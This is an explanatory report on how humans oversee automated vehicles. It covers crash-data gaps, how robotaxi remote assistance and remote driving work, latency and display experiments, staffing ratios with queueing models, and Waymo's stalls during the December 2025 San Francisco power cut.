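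The same problem affects the finding that Autopilot drivers often had at least 5 seconds to react. Many of the crashes were probably avoidable, but the finding doesn't show that drivers usually crash when they have that much time, because the count leaves out those who looked up and braked in time.

Uber's records list 37 crashes and other incidents involving its test cars in automated mode over about 18 months before the Tempe crash. In most, another vehicle had hit the Uber car. In one, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car. This takeover would not have appeared in the crash records if the parking space had been empty.

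Uber's operators also told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The software could not reliably anticipate such crossings, so operators may have prevented collisions before this crash. Some pedestrians presumably waited or got out of the way, and the car may have handled other crossings correctly. The crash files don't show which of these happened.

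Even the number of crashes is uncertain. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash, but manufacturers can only report crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later when NTSB contacted the company.

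Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total, while nine other manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars automatically send the company far more crash data than other manufacturers' cars send them, so the comparison doesn't show that Teslas crash more often. Tesla's count is also incomplete. NHTSA found that the company mostly received data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States set off an airbag.

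Comparing whole fleets avoids some of these problems, because interventions that prevent crashes lower the crash total even if nobody records them. NTSB cites a 2024 IIHS study that compared Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 systems to similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. After adjusting for other differences, the study found that the Level 2 cars did not have a lower crash rate. This suggests that adding driver-supervised automation brought no measurable safety gain in those models. But the study covered older systems from two manufacturers, and it measured the combined performance of driver and automation, not how often drivers intervened to prevent a crash.

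To measure that, a company could record every intervention and simulate what would have happened without it. Uber did something similar after the Tempe crash, replaying it with newer software and finding that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The method depends on guesses about what other people would have done. A simulated pedestrian may keep walking where a real one would have jumped back, so the company could credit its drivers with preventing crashes that would never have happened. The company would also need to search the recordings for errors that drivers missed but that caused no harm, or the list would again include only the times when somebody took over.

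## How remote operators help, and what experiments say about them

A driverless robotaxi gets human help over a mobile network from an operator who may be thousands of kilometres away. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they provide this help. Interiano (2026) replied for the driverless-truck company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox also replied by letter. None would say how often its vehicles need help.

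### One remote assistance session

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a robotaxi that reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and its software can't determine which lane they close. The car slows or stops if necessary and sends a question to a pool of agents. Waymo's system then matches the question with an agent certified for that kind of request.

The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see what happened before the call. Often the agent only has to answer the question, for instance by saying which lane is closed. In harder cases, the agent can request a particular lane or draw a suggested path.

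The software then compares the advice with what the sensors currently detect, and follows it, waits or rejects it. In its letter to Markey, Waymo mentions a car that held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Once the car moves off, the agent returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city.

Waymo says its remote agents answer a car's question in "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and it resolves most of its questions before anyone replies. Motional's cars typically stop first, then send a question with a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. If that doesn't work, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

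### Which companies allow remote driving

Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox all told Markey that their operators can't or don't drive vehicles remotely. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its operators can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). This lets them, for example, move the car out of a dangerous position without waiting for someone to arrive.

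If a Waymo car stops partly in a lane of a fast road, a specialist in the United States can remotely move it onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had done this only in training. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide have remote operators who can drive the vehicles, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

Shi and colleagues propose a technical test for distinguishing remote assistance from remote driving. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a movement and then acts on the plan. The operator is assisting if the software uses their input in sensing or planning, and driving if the input goes straight to the controls. The operator's equipment doesn't matter, so turning a steering wheel would count as assistance if it only showed that the car should go around an object and the car worked out its own path. By this test, Waymo's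 creeping tool could be either, depending on whether the planning software processes the command first.

Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that remote driving can solve more problems than remote assistance. A remote driver could take a truck through several kilometres of road without lane markings, or take over before the truck has to stop. They say a remote assistant can help only once the vehicle has stopped, and that stopping may disrupt traffic. Hans works for Vay, a company that provides remote driving. The claim that the vehicle must stop first seems too restrictive for a car that can keep driving while it waits for an answer. But remote assistance depends on software that can drive the next stretch once somebody has explained it.

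### The car that never asks

Both kinds of help normally begin with a request, so neither can help when the software makes an error without detecting it. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software reported no fault, so a remote assistant would have received no request. Even if the software had sent one when it first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact, the assistant would have had very little time to reply.

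Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, writes in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect that it was time to ask for help. For example, robotaxis from two companies have driven into freshly poured concrete. Koopman also warns against judging a company by how rarely its cars ask for help, because pressure to reduce requests could discourage cautious requests.

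Waymo says its cars also request remote help when they could confidently proceed without it. These requests should catch some doubtful cases with little disruption, since the car keeps control and can withdraw the request if the scene clears. They don't help when the software has missed an object altogether.

A company could instead have people watch the video and step in without being asked, which Shi and colleagues call proactive assistance. Waymo says its agents do not monitor vehicles this way, and Tesla's agents connect only when internal software assigns them a vehicle. An operator who watched continuously would struggle to stay alert for rare failures, as a supervising driver does, and would also see each failure late.

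### How far a car travels during the delay

The delay, or latency, is the time information takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator, excluding the time the operator spends thinking. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, gives the delays below. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a car covers 13.4 metres per second.

| Company | One-way delay | Distance covered at 30 mph |
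|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 1.3–1.9 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 6.7 m |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | 2.0 m |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | 3.4 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.7 m |
| Motional, vehicle to operator | 300 ms | 4.0 m |
| Motional, operator to vehicle | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 4.5 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure given | – |

The figures aren't strictly comparable. Waymo's are medians, for instance, and the companies may not all start and stop timing at the same points.

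Remote driving adds a delay in each direction, as the video travels to the operator and the command travels back to the car. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 28.5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h). A driver in the car who reacts in 1 second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops just in time. A remote driver who reacts equally fast, with a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, starts braking 4 metres later and hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, the impact speed is about 32 km/h.

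Low speed removes most of the extra distance a car travels because of the delay. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres during a total delay of 300 milliseconds. Tesla also says it checks the quality of the connection before its operators can take control, but it gives no delay figure, so nobody outside the company can repeat this calculation for its cars.

A delay of a quarter of a second hardly matters when an agent is advising a stopped car, but the scene can still change while the agent is thinking. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers 25 metres in the 5 seconds an agent might take to answer, but only half a metre in the extra tenth of a second the answer takes to arrive from the Philippines.

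Waymo says it did not design remote assistance for avoiding collisions. If its cars relied on assistants for that, Markey's office would have a strong objection when it argues that every millisecond counts for a vehicle in sudden danger. The office acknowledges in its report that no research has identified a delay that makes assistance dangerous.

Waymo's reply on distance is also only partly convincing. Waymo says the network route matters much more than physical distance, and that two of its US centres have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart. But signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the roughly 11,000 kilometres between California and the Philippines account for at least 55 of the extra 100 milliseconds.

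### Experiments on delay

A delay also makes ordinary steering harder. The operator turns the wheel, sees no response yet, turns it further, and then has to correct the excess. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) reviews studies in which operators overcompensated like this or adopted a slow "move and wait" strategy.

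Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019), in *Teleoperation*, had 28 people drive in a simulator with different delays. A delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to worsen their driving, and they lost confidence in remote driving during the study. Markey's office cites this experiment as evidence that 300 milliseconds "can make remote driving dangerous", but that claim goes further than the experiment's finding that performance declined in a simulator.

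Musicant and colleagues describe a simulator study by Brudnak in which a 500-millisecond delay made people drive 30% more slowly and stray about two and a half times as far from the intended path. A predictive display, which shows where the vehicle should be by now, brought their speed back to about 90% of normal. It also reduced the path errors by 35%, but they were still about 60% larger than with no delay.

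Musicant and colleagues tested a delay closer to those of current mobile networks. Twenty-nine students drove a simulated city route with pedestrian crossings, traffic lights and overtaking. Each drove it with a 50-millisecond delay, with a 150-millisecond delay, and with a 150-millisecond delay plus a predictive display. Steering and braking were slightly sharper with the longer delay, but neither performance nor workload was significantly worse. The predictive display didn't help, perhaps because there was little to correct.

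That result is encouraging for remote driving in cities, but it doesn't prove that a 150-millisecond delay is harmless. Twenty-nine participants may be too few to reveal a small increase in crashes, and an earlier study by Musicant, Botzer and Shoval found more hard steering at 150 milliseconds than at 50. The delay in the newer experiment was the total time between the operator's action and its visible effect, while most of the companies' figures cover only one direction. If commands took as long to arrive as video, Waymo's 150 milliseconds would become a total of 300, about the level at which Neumeier's participants drove worse.

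Researchers disagree about whether a variable delay is worse than a constant one. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which operators coped better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. Those delays differed in both size and variability, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. In the experiment by Neumeier and colleagues, variable delay did not consistently worsen driving.

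### Understanding a scene through a screen

Someone who joins a drive in the middle has to work out what is happening before they can give useful help. Koopman estimates, without measurements, that 10 seconds may be enough on an empty highway, but that a driver might need 45 seconds to a minute when a situation is already going badly wrong. A car at 30 mph would cover 600 to 800 metres in 45 seconds to a minute. In an experiment described earlier, people needed at least 7 seconds of video just to reconstruct the layout of a traffic scene.

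Waymo's figure of a "matter of seconds" doesn't necessarily contradict Koopman's figure of a minute. Waymo's agents also handle simple requests, such as checking whether a car is clean or occupied, which shorten the average time. As with takeover times, the useful figure would be how long agents need for the hardest few per cent of calls. Waymo also judges its agents partly on handling time, which could encourage them to answer before they understand a difficult scene, although it measures correctness too.

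A remote operator can't feel the vehicle move, may not hear the surroundings, and has trouble judging distance on a flat screen. A bird's-eye view might help with distance, but in a 2023 study by Boker and Lanir, it sometimes made important features harder to notice. The 150 participants, recruited online, looked at such views without driving.

*Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) reports a field test in which eighteen participants, mostly students, drove a real, car-sized electric vehicle. The course was about 40 metres long, with a parking space, a tight turn, obstacles and a stop line. Each participant drove one lap with each of three displays: video from three cameras, a view from above built from lidar measurements, and forward video combined with a lidar view from above.

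| Average result | Cameras | Lidar | Cameras and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (0–100, higher is better) | 64.7 | 51.1 | 77.9 |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 42.7 | 48.0 | 34.6 |
| Time per lap | 149 s | 168 s | 144 s |
| Distance from stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |
| Collisions per lap | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Participants rated the combined display significantly more usable than either the lidar or the camera display. It was also significantly faster and less demanding to use than lidar alone, but its advantages over cameras in time and workload could have been due to chance.

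The paper concludes that the combined display "maximizes safety margins", but the collision figures don't support this. People hit slightly more obstacles with it than with cameras alone, and none of the differences in collisions was significant. The researchers also removed about 7% of the measurements as outliers so that extreme manoeuvres would not skew the results. That may be reasonable for comparing displays, but a safety engineer would most want to know about those manoeuvres.

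Participants hit an average of at least one obstacle per lap with every display, even though they had practised for as long as they liked, the light was good, and the video link added no more than 25 milliseconds of delay. The researchers did not measure the total delay. Most participants had little or no experience of remote driving, so trained operators would presumably do better, but the result still makes Tesla's low speed limit look sensible.

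Better displays can't restore information that the sensors failed to collect. If low sun has turned the forward camera's image white, a remote operator who relies on that camera sees only white. A driver in the car can lower the visor or look out of a side window. Remote help is therefore poorly suited to the low-sun failure in the opening example, unless the car has a sensor that glare doesn't affect, such as a lidar that could show the stopped traffic.

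### Can the car check the advice?

All seven companies told Markey that their software would not follow unsafe advice. Zoox said that even if an operator saw outdated video, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicted with reality. Motional said its cars would not proceed if they detected an object in the planned path, whatever the operator suggested.

This protection works well when the software recognizes the danger, as with Waymo's cyclist. It is weaker when the car requested help because it could not interpret the scene. Suppose the software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, and an operator tells it that the road is clear. The advice helps only if it can override the software's classification, but then it could also override a correct classification if the operator mistook a real object for a shadow.

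Shi and colleagues similarly warn that advice can lead a car to ignore an object it had detected and enter an area it wasn't designed to handle, where it can't reliably avoid collisions. An operator must then watch continuously, they say, which in effect makes the assistant a supervisor who sees the scene with a delay.

A lost connection is most dangerous while an operator is guiding a car through a situation it can't handle alone. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of roadworks. If the connection fails halfway through, the car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a car on an urban road with another following, and judged straight-line emergency braking unsafe under their assumptions.

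They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without the connection. Waymo, Motional and Nuro say their vehicles can already reach a safe state if they lose contact. The companies' letters don't show whether the vehicles can do so in the middle of roadworks that the software could not interpret.

### Advice or driving

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote agents who respond to requests, do not monitor cars continuously, and provide information that the software can reject. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and, according to Waymo, confirmed that it followed an industry code of practice for remote assistance. Most of what Waymo describes is assistance by the test that Shi and colleagues propose.

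Koopman accepts that Waymo's remote agents don't have full control of the cars but calls them drivers anyway. In one San Francisco case, an assistant told a robotaxi that a red light was green, and the car entered the junction. Koopman asks what the assistant was doing if not driving, since people would normally blame the driver for such a decision. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman also dismisses the argument that advice is only "one additional input" to the software, because the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just one input to a computer.

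He suggests that a Waymo car may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever it asks for help. He is right that a person briefly does part of the perception, but calling the assistant a Level 2 driver would overstate the protection they provide. A Level 2 driver has to watch the road throughout and can brake at once, whereas an assistant who answers a question about a traffic light may be unable to stop the car if the answer is wrong.

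Waymo and Koopman disagree partly because Waymo defines assistance by who operates the controls, while Koopman is concerned with whose mistake can cause a crash. Under Waymo's definition, an agent who answers a question about a traffic light is only assisting, but a wrong answer can injure someone as badly as a steering error. Changing Lanes, which defends Waymo's approach, compares the agents to air traffic controllers, but controllers' qualifications and errors matter even though they don't fly the aircraft.

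Koopman argues for judging the safety of the car and its remote assistants together. He doesn't want every crash blamed on a remote worker, who may live in another country and have little power over the system. A joint assessment seems more useful than settling on what to call the remote worker, though a court may still need a name for the role to decide who is liable.

### Licences, locations and shifts

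If assistants are drivers, they arguably need the licence that local drivers need. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with operators overseas. About half of its operators are in Arizona and Michigan and the other half are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Those in the Philippines must hold a licence valid there, have a clean driving record and speak good English. Waymo says it trains them on local US road rules and reserves the most complex emergencies for a team in the United States.

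Markey's office says a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one, because traffic rules differ. It cites a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave the car wrong information, but the office does not know whether that assistant had a US licence. At the other companies, all operators hold US licences, except a few at Motional who can't get one because of a physical disability.

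Working hours vary more than licences do. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks, while May Mobility requires a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Tesla's operators typically spend 7.5 hours a shift at their desks. Laboratory results on the vigilance decrement suggest that May's frequent breaks are a sensible precaution, although they don't apply directly to people who answer calls instead of watching continuously. An operator who takes a call late in a 12-hour night shift must still be able to understand an unfamiliar street quickly.

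Markey has said he will introduce legislation on where operators work, what qualifications they need, how much delay to allow and what companies must report. The reporting requirements may be the most useful part, because no company's letter gives error rates by location, licence or hours worked. Without those rates, people outside the companies can't tell whether assistants make more mistakes when they work from Manila, hold a Philippine licence or are tired.

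## How many vehicles one remote operator can cover

Remote operators save a robotaxi company money only if each can look after many cars. The assistance ratio is the number of vehicles in service per remote operator on duty. In February 2026, Waymo had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty at any given time, or about 43 vehicles per agent.

### Seats and employees

Waymo would need to employ roughly 350 agents to keep 70 on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so filling one position day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays and sickness. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that the company "employs" 70 remote operators. If that were right, only about 14 would be on duty at a time, and each would cover more than 200 cars.

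The figure of 43 vehicles per agent is probably too high, because it counts the whole fleet of 3,000, and some vehicles are always charging or being cleaned. If two-thirds are on the road, each agent covers about 29. However, the 70 agents include a team that handles collisions and emergencies, so not all of them are free for routine questions, which raises the number of vehicles each remaining agent covers.

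The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Cruise told CNBC the same month that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Both figures can be right, because the Times figure covered operations staff in general, not only remote assistants.

| Company | Date | Vehicles per remote operator |
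|---|---|---|
| Cruise | November 2023 | 15–20 |
| Pony.ai (China) | Early 2025 | 20, with a goal of 30 by the end of the year |
| Waymo | February 2026 | About 43, counting the whole fleet |

The Pony.ai figures come from an analysis that Human Progress reproduces from the newsletter The AV Market Strategist. Pony.ai has since grown to more than 1,700 robotaxis, according to its *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), but the prepared remarks of its technology chief, Tiancheng Lou, include no newer ratio.

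Waymo's fleet has also grown, and Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts it at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. If 70 agents were still on duty, each would cover about 60 vehicles, but Waymo has probably hired more agents.

### What a ratio says about autonomy

Waymo's ratio rules out the idea that people in an office are steering the cars, because 70 people can't steer thousands of cars at once. But it doesn't show how often the cars need help, so it doesn't prove the newsletter's claim that the software handles the vast majority of driving situations without human input. None of the seven companies would tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their cars need help. His office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy.

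Waymo's published figures imply that its agents can spend at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride on average, enough for three or four 30-second requests. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the cars give more than 400,000 rides a week. The actual time per ride could be far lower, because a company that wants quick answers has to keep some agents idle.

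The same figures allow a rough comparison with Cruise, which said in 2023 that its cars were in remote assistance sessions 2% to 4% of the time. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 267,000 hours if they average 15 mph. Waymo's agents could be helping for up to 4% of that time. Its cars may well need much less help than Cruise's did, but the staffing figures aren't enough to show it.

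A company can also raise its ratio without improving its software at all, simply by letting cars wait longer for an answer.

### How a queue builds up

The workload of a remote centre depends on three things:

load = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × handling time in hours

Multiplying the number of cars by the requests each makes per hour and the hours each request takes gives the average number of agents who need to be working at once. If 3,000 cars each ask for help four times an hour and each request takes an agent 30 seconds (1/120 of an hour), that is 3,000 × 4 × 1/120, or 100 agents. If only 70 are on duty, they can clear 8,400 requests an hour while 12,000 arrive, so the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour.

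If each car can have only one request open at a time, the backlog can't exceed the size of the fleet, as it would after an hour at that rate, because a waiting car sends no new requests. About 600 cars would be stuck after the first 15 minutes. As more cars stop, fewer are left to send requests, so the queue levels off once 30% of the fleet has stopped. At that point, 2,100 cars are still driving and sending 8,400 requests an hour, while 900 are stuck, with 70 getting help and 830 waiting about six minutes each.

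Waiting can also become a problem before the load exceeds the number of agents. The standard model for this is Erlang C, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. It assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, that handling times vary around an average, and that the next free agent takes the request that has waited longest. The average wait is then

wait = chance of having to wait × handling time / (agents − load)

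For 3,000 cars, 70 agents and an average handling time of 30 seconds, the model gives these results:

| Requests per car per hour | Load (agents) | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50 | 0.5% | Under 0.01 s |
| 2.4 | 60 | 15% | 0.4 s |
| 2.6 | 65 | 44% | 2.6 s |
| 2.76 | 69 | 86% | 26 s |
| 2.8 or more | 70 or more | Nearly all | Keeps growing in this model |

Between the second row and the fourth, requests rise by 15% and the average wait becomes about 60 times as long. A modest increase in requests would therefore overload the centre even when waits are under half a second, though a manager might take such short waits as a sign of ample spare capacity.

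Smaller fleets also need more agents per car to keep waits short. A company a tenth as large, with 300 cars, 7 agents and 2.4 requests per car per hour, would have the same software and the same ratio of cars to agents. But its average wait would be 18 seconds instead of 0.4, because a few simultaneous requests can occupy every agent. To get the wait below half a second, it would need 11 agents, or one for every 27 cars. Part of the gap between Waymo's ratio and those of smaller companies may therefore reflect fleet size rather than better driving.

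Handling time has the largest effect when the operator drives the vehicle. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, a 2023 simulation of remotely driven trucks, considered 125 operators doing the work of 250 drivers. The saving came mainly from the gaps between trips, when an operator could drive another truck. The best ratio depended on how long the company would let trucks queue for an operator. Two vehicles per operator is far fewer than 43 because each of these operators has to stay with a truck while it drives.

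### When requests come together

Erlang C assumes that cars request help independently of one another. That is reasonable when the cause is a badly parked van, but not when it is a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update, which can make hundreds of cars request help at once.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out how to staff a centre whose requests arrive in large batches. Each batch would come from a single car that predicts trouble, simulates many ways the next few moments could unfold, and sends each version to a different operator, so that an answer is ready whichever one happens. They concluded that staffing a remote centre would still take far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car.

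Their mathematics also applies when each request comes from a different car. If requests are independent, a large centre needs proportionally little spare capacity, because random peaks and lulls largely cancel out. If requests arrive in batches that grow in proportion to the fleet, the peaks don't cancel out, and a large centre needs proportionally as much spare capacity as a small one. A company that planned its staffing from average demand would miss this need.

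*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers an extreme case, starting from Goodall's earlier queueing-theory estimate of how many remote operators the United States would need if all its vehicles drove themselves. If an emergency lockdown produced 147,000 simultaneous requests, the country's 19,072 remote drivers would face nearly eight requests each. Remote driving can take many minutes per vehicle, so the last vehicles in line could wait for hours.

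### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

| Time | Event |
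|---|---|
| 12 noon | First traffic signals go dark; cars cope without notable trouble |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the recall |
| 11 pm | End of the period the figures cover |

During those 11 hours, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that the company logged as needing outside help, an average of about two per car. KQED and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

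Waymo says some of these stops were due to ordinary traffic rather than a dark signal, and that it can't always tell without manual review whether a car needed the help. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The remaining stops number about 60, which is consistent with the 63 manual retrievals that SFCTA reports.

The average load that day looks easy to manage. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). If every crossing had needed a 30-second confirmation and the requests had been spread evenly over 11 hours, five or six agents could have handled them. Even if half the crossings had fallen within one hour, they would have occupied only about 29 agents.

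The system may have failed to keep up because requests arrived in bunches, because they took longer to handle, or both. If all 829 cars had asked for help at the same moment, and 70 agents had had no other work, the last car would have waited about six minutes and about 550 would have stood still for more than two. At two minutes per request, the busy hour would have needed 117 agents, and judging a dark, jammed junction on a screen could easily take that long. Waymo hasn't said how many agents were available that evening or how long they took, so it's unclear which mattered more.

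The delays may also have compounded, because a car waiting at a junction adds to the jam and gives the cars behind it a harder scene to handle and another reason to ask for help. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause "spiraling delays" worse than a staff shortage alone would produce. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents freed them would have mattered. Smith presented this as speculation, before Waymo had confirmed a backlog.

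Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The timeline supports this, since signals had been dark for about five hours before requests surged, and Waymo took nearly another hour to suspend the service. Waymo had some excuse for the delay. The Voice of San Francisco reports that its representatives told a city hearing in March 2026 that the utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, and that the company didn't want to cancel trips with passengers on board.

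Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and can now mark a whole area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In the hypothetical fleet, halving the requests from four an hour to two would nearly eliminate waiting, whereas keeping up with four an hour would take more than 100 agents. Reducing confirmations would therefore cost much less than adding staff, but it also removes a check on the software's judgement at junctions where it had been unsure. The fix is also specific to power cuts, and a different emergency would produce different kinds of requests.

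On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A remote agent can't recharge a car, so the scarce resource in those cases is tow trucks, which an assistance ratio doesn't include.

Pony.ai tries to prevent such jams through dispatching. Lou says its software staggers cars heading for the same place so that they don't all reach a junction together, and warns the rest of the fleet when a road is blocked. Rescue crews are supposed to reach a car in trouble within minutes. Lou was addressing investors and gave no figures for how well these measures work.

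### What the stopped cars cost other people

A robotaxi that waits six minutes for an answer may only annoy its passenger, but it can do more harm to other people. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services during the power cut. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

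Waymo's filing is much less specific. In it, the company says it can't speculate about first responders' experience and mentions two cars that responders moved by hand. This may be accurate as far as Waymo knew, but a car doesn't record that an ambulance took another street to avoid it. The city's departments are better placed to notice such delays, but they also want more control over robotaxis, which gives them a reason to emphasise the delays.

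Firefighters can phone Waymo to ask for a stalled car to be moved, but this line also had a queue during the outage. The city's dispatch centre called it 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the mayor had to phone Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the road. Events that overload remote assistance also overload the phone line, because each stuck car may prompt a call.

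How long the cars blocked traffic remains unclear. Waymo at first refused to disclose even the number of stops, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports, and released it only at the end of January. At the March hearing it still declined to say how long the stops had lasted. Cruise had not disclosed the duration of its unexpected stops either, a complaint the City & County of San Francisco made in its slides *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The city's own records show those stops lasting from minutes to hours.

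Smith also thinks Level 3 is arguably a better label than Level 4 if a car simply pauses in a live traffic lane until somebody answers, in a way a human driver would not. On that view, the car depends on the remote agent as a fallback, and it has no fallback while it waits several minutes in a queue.

### Deciding which car gets help first

A car that is blocking an ambulance needs help sooner than most others in the queue. In the overloaded fleet described above, 830 cars wait about six minutes each. If 5% of requests are urgent and agents always take those first, an urgent request waits about half a second, because one of the 70 agents becomes free that often. Everyone else waits about 20 seconds longer. Ranking requests doesn't reduce the total work, but it is well worth doing if the centre can tell which ones are urgent.

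Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems, but gave no details. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to automate triage. Each car sends a message with the nearby lane markings, the objects it has detected and the path it plans to take. The message is about 40 kilobytes, roughly 600 times smaller than the raw camera images. A language model in a data centre then describes the scene, assesses the plan and rates how urgently an operator should look, from 0 for a safe and efficient manoeuvre to 10 for immediate danger.

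The team trained and tested FleetAgent on recorded drives, replacing some of the human drivers' paths with unsuitable ones, such as accelerating where the driver had kept a steady speed. Its failure rate at judging when to intervene was 19.9% lower than that of a standard model given the same information as text. It took an average of 4.4 seconds to respond, during which a car at 48 km/h travels 59 metres, so it is better suited to sorting a queue than to preventing a collision.

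FleetAgent doesn't depend on the car requesting help, so it might catch silent failures, in which the car's confidence is high but it is about to make a mistake. But it receives only what the car's own perception has detected, so a pedestrian the car has missed won't be in the message. The rating scale also has a gap, because a score of 5, "safe but inefficient", seems to describe a car standing still at a junction even when a fire engine is behind it. Peng and colleagues tested the system on recorded data, not on a working fleet, where operators might come to trust its scores too much.

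### Delivery robots

Sidewalk delivery robots are a useful comparison because one company has published figures on both staffing and human interventions. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, cites a Korea Times report on Baemin's robots in Seoul. Over two years, human interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their original number, and the number of robots each operator could supervise rose from two or three to more than 20.

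These numbers fit the load formula. If each robot needs an eighth as much help, an operator should be able to cover eight times as many, or 16 to 24. Better robots, rather than longer waits, therefore probably account for most of the higher ratio. Outsiders can work this out because both figures are public, but they can't do the same for any robotaxi company. Serve Robotics, which runs more than 2,000 robots in the United States, says new software has cut interventions by a third. By the same reasoning, each of its operators could cover about 50% more robots.

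Baemin's robots cover 99.2% of their distance without help. The remaining 0.8% is 8 metres in every kilometre, about enough to cross one small street. It may take up much more than 0.8% of the time, because robots tend to need help where they have slowed down or stopped. An operator's workload depends on that time rather than on the distance.

A robot can also wait longer than a car can, because it is small and slow and usually blocks a pavement, not a traffic lane. A ratio of 20 robots per operator is therefore weak evidence of how many two-tonne cars one person could safely cover. Waiting robots can still cause harm, and Tandon and colleagues list a 2025 case in which a delivery robot got in the way of a fire truck.

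### Rules on remote staff

According to an analysis reproduced by Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, partly for safety and partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the requirement.

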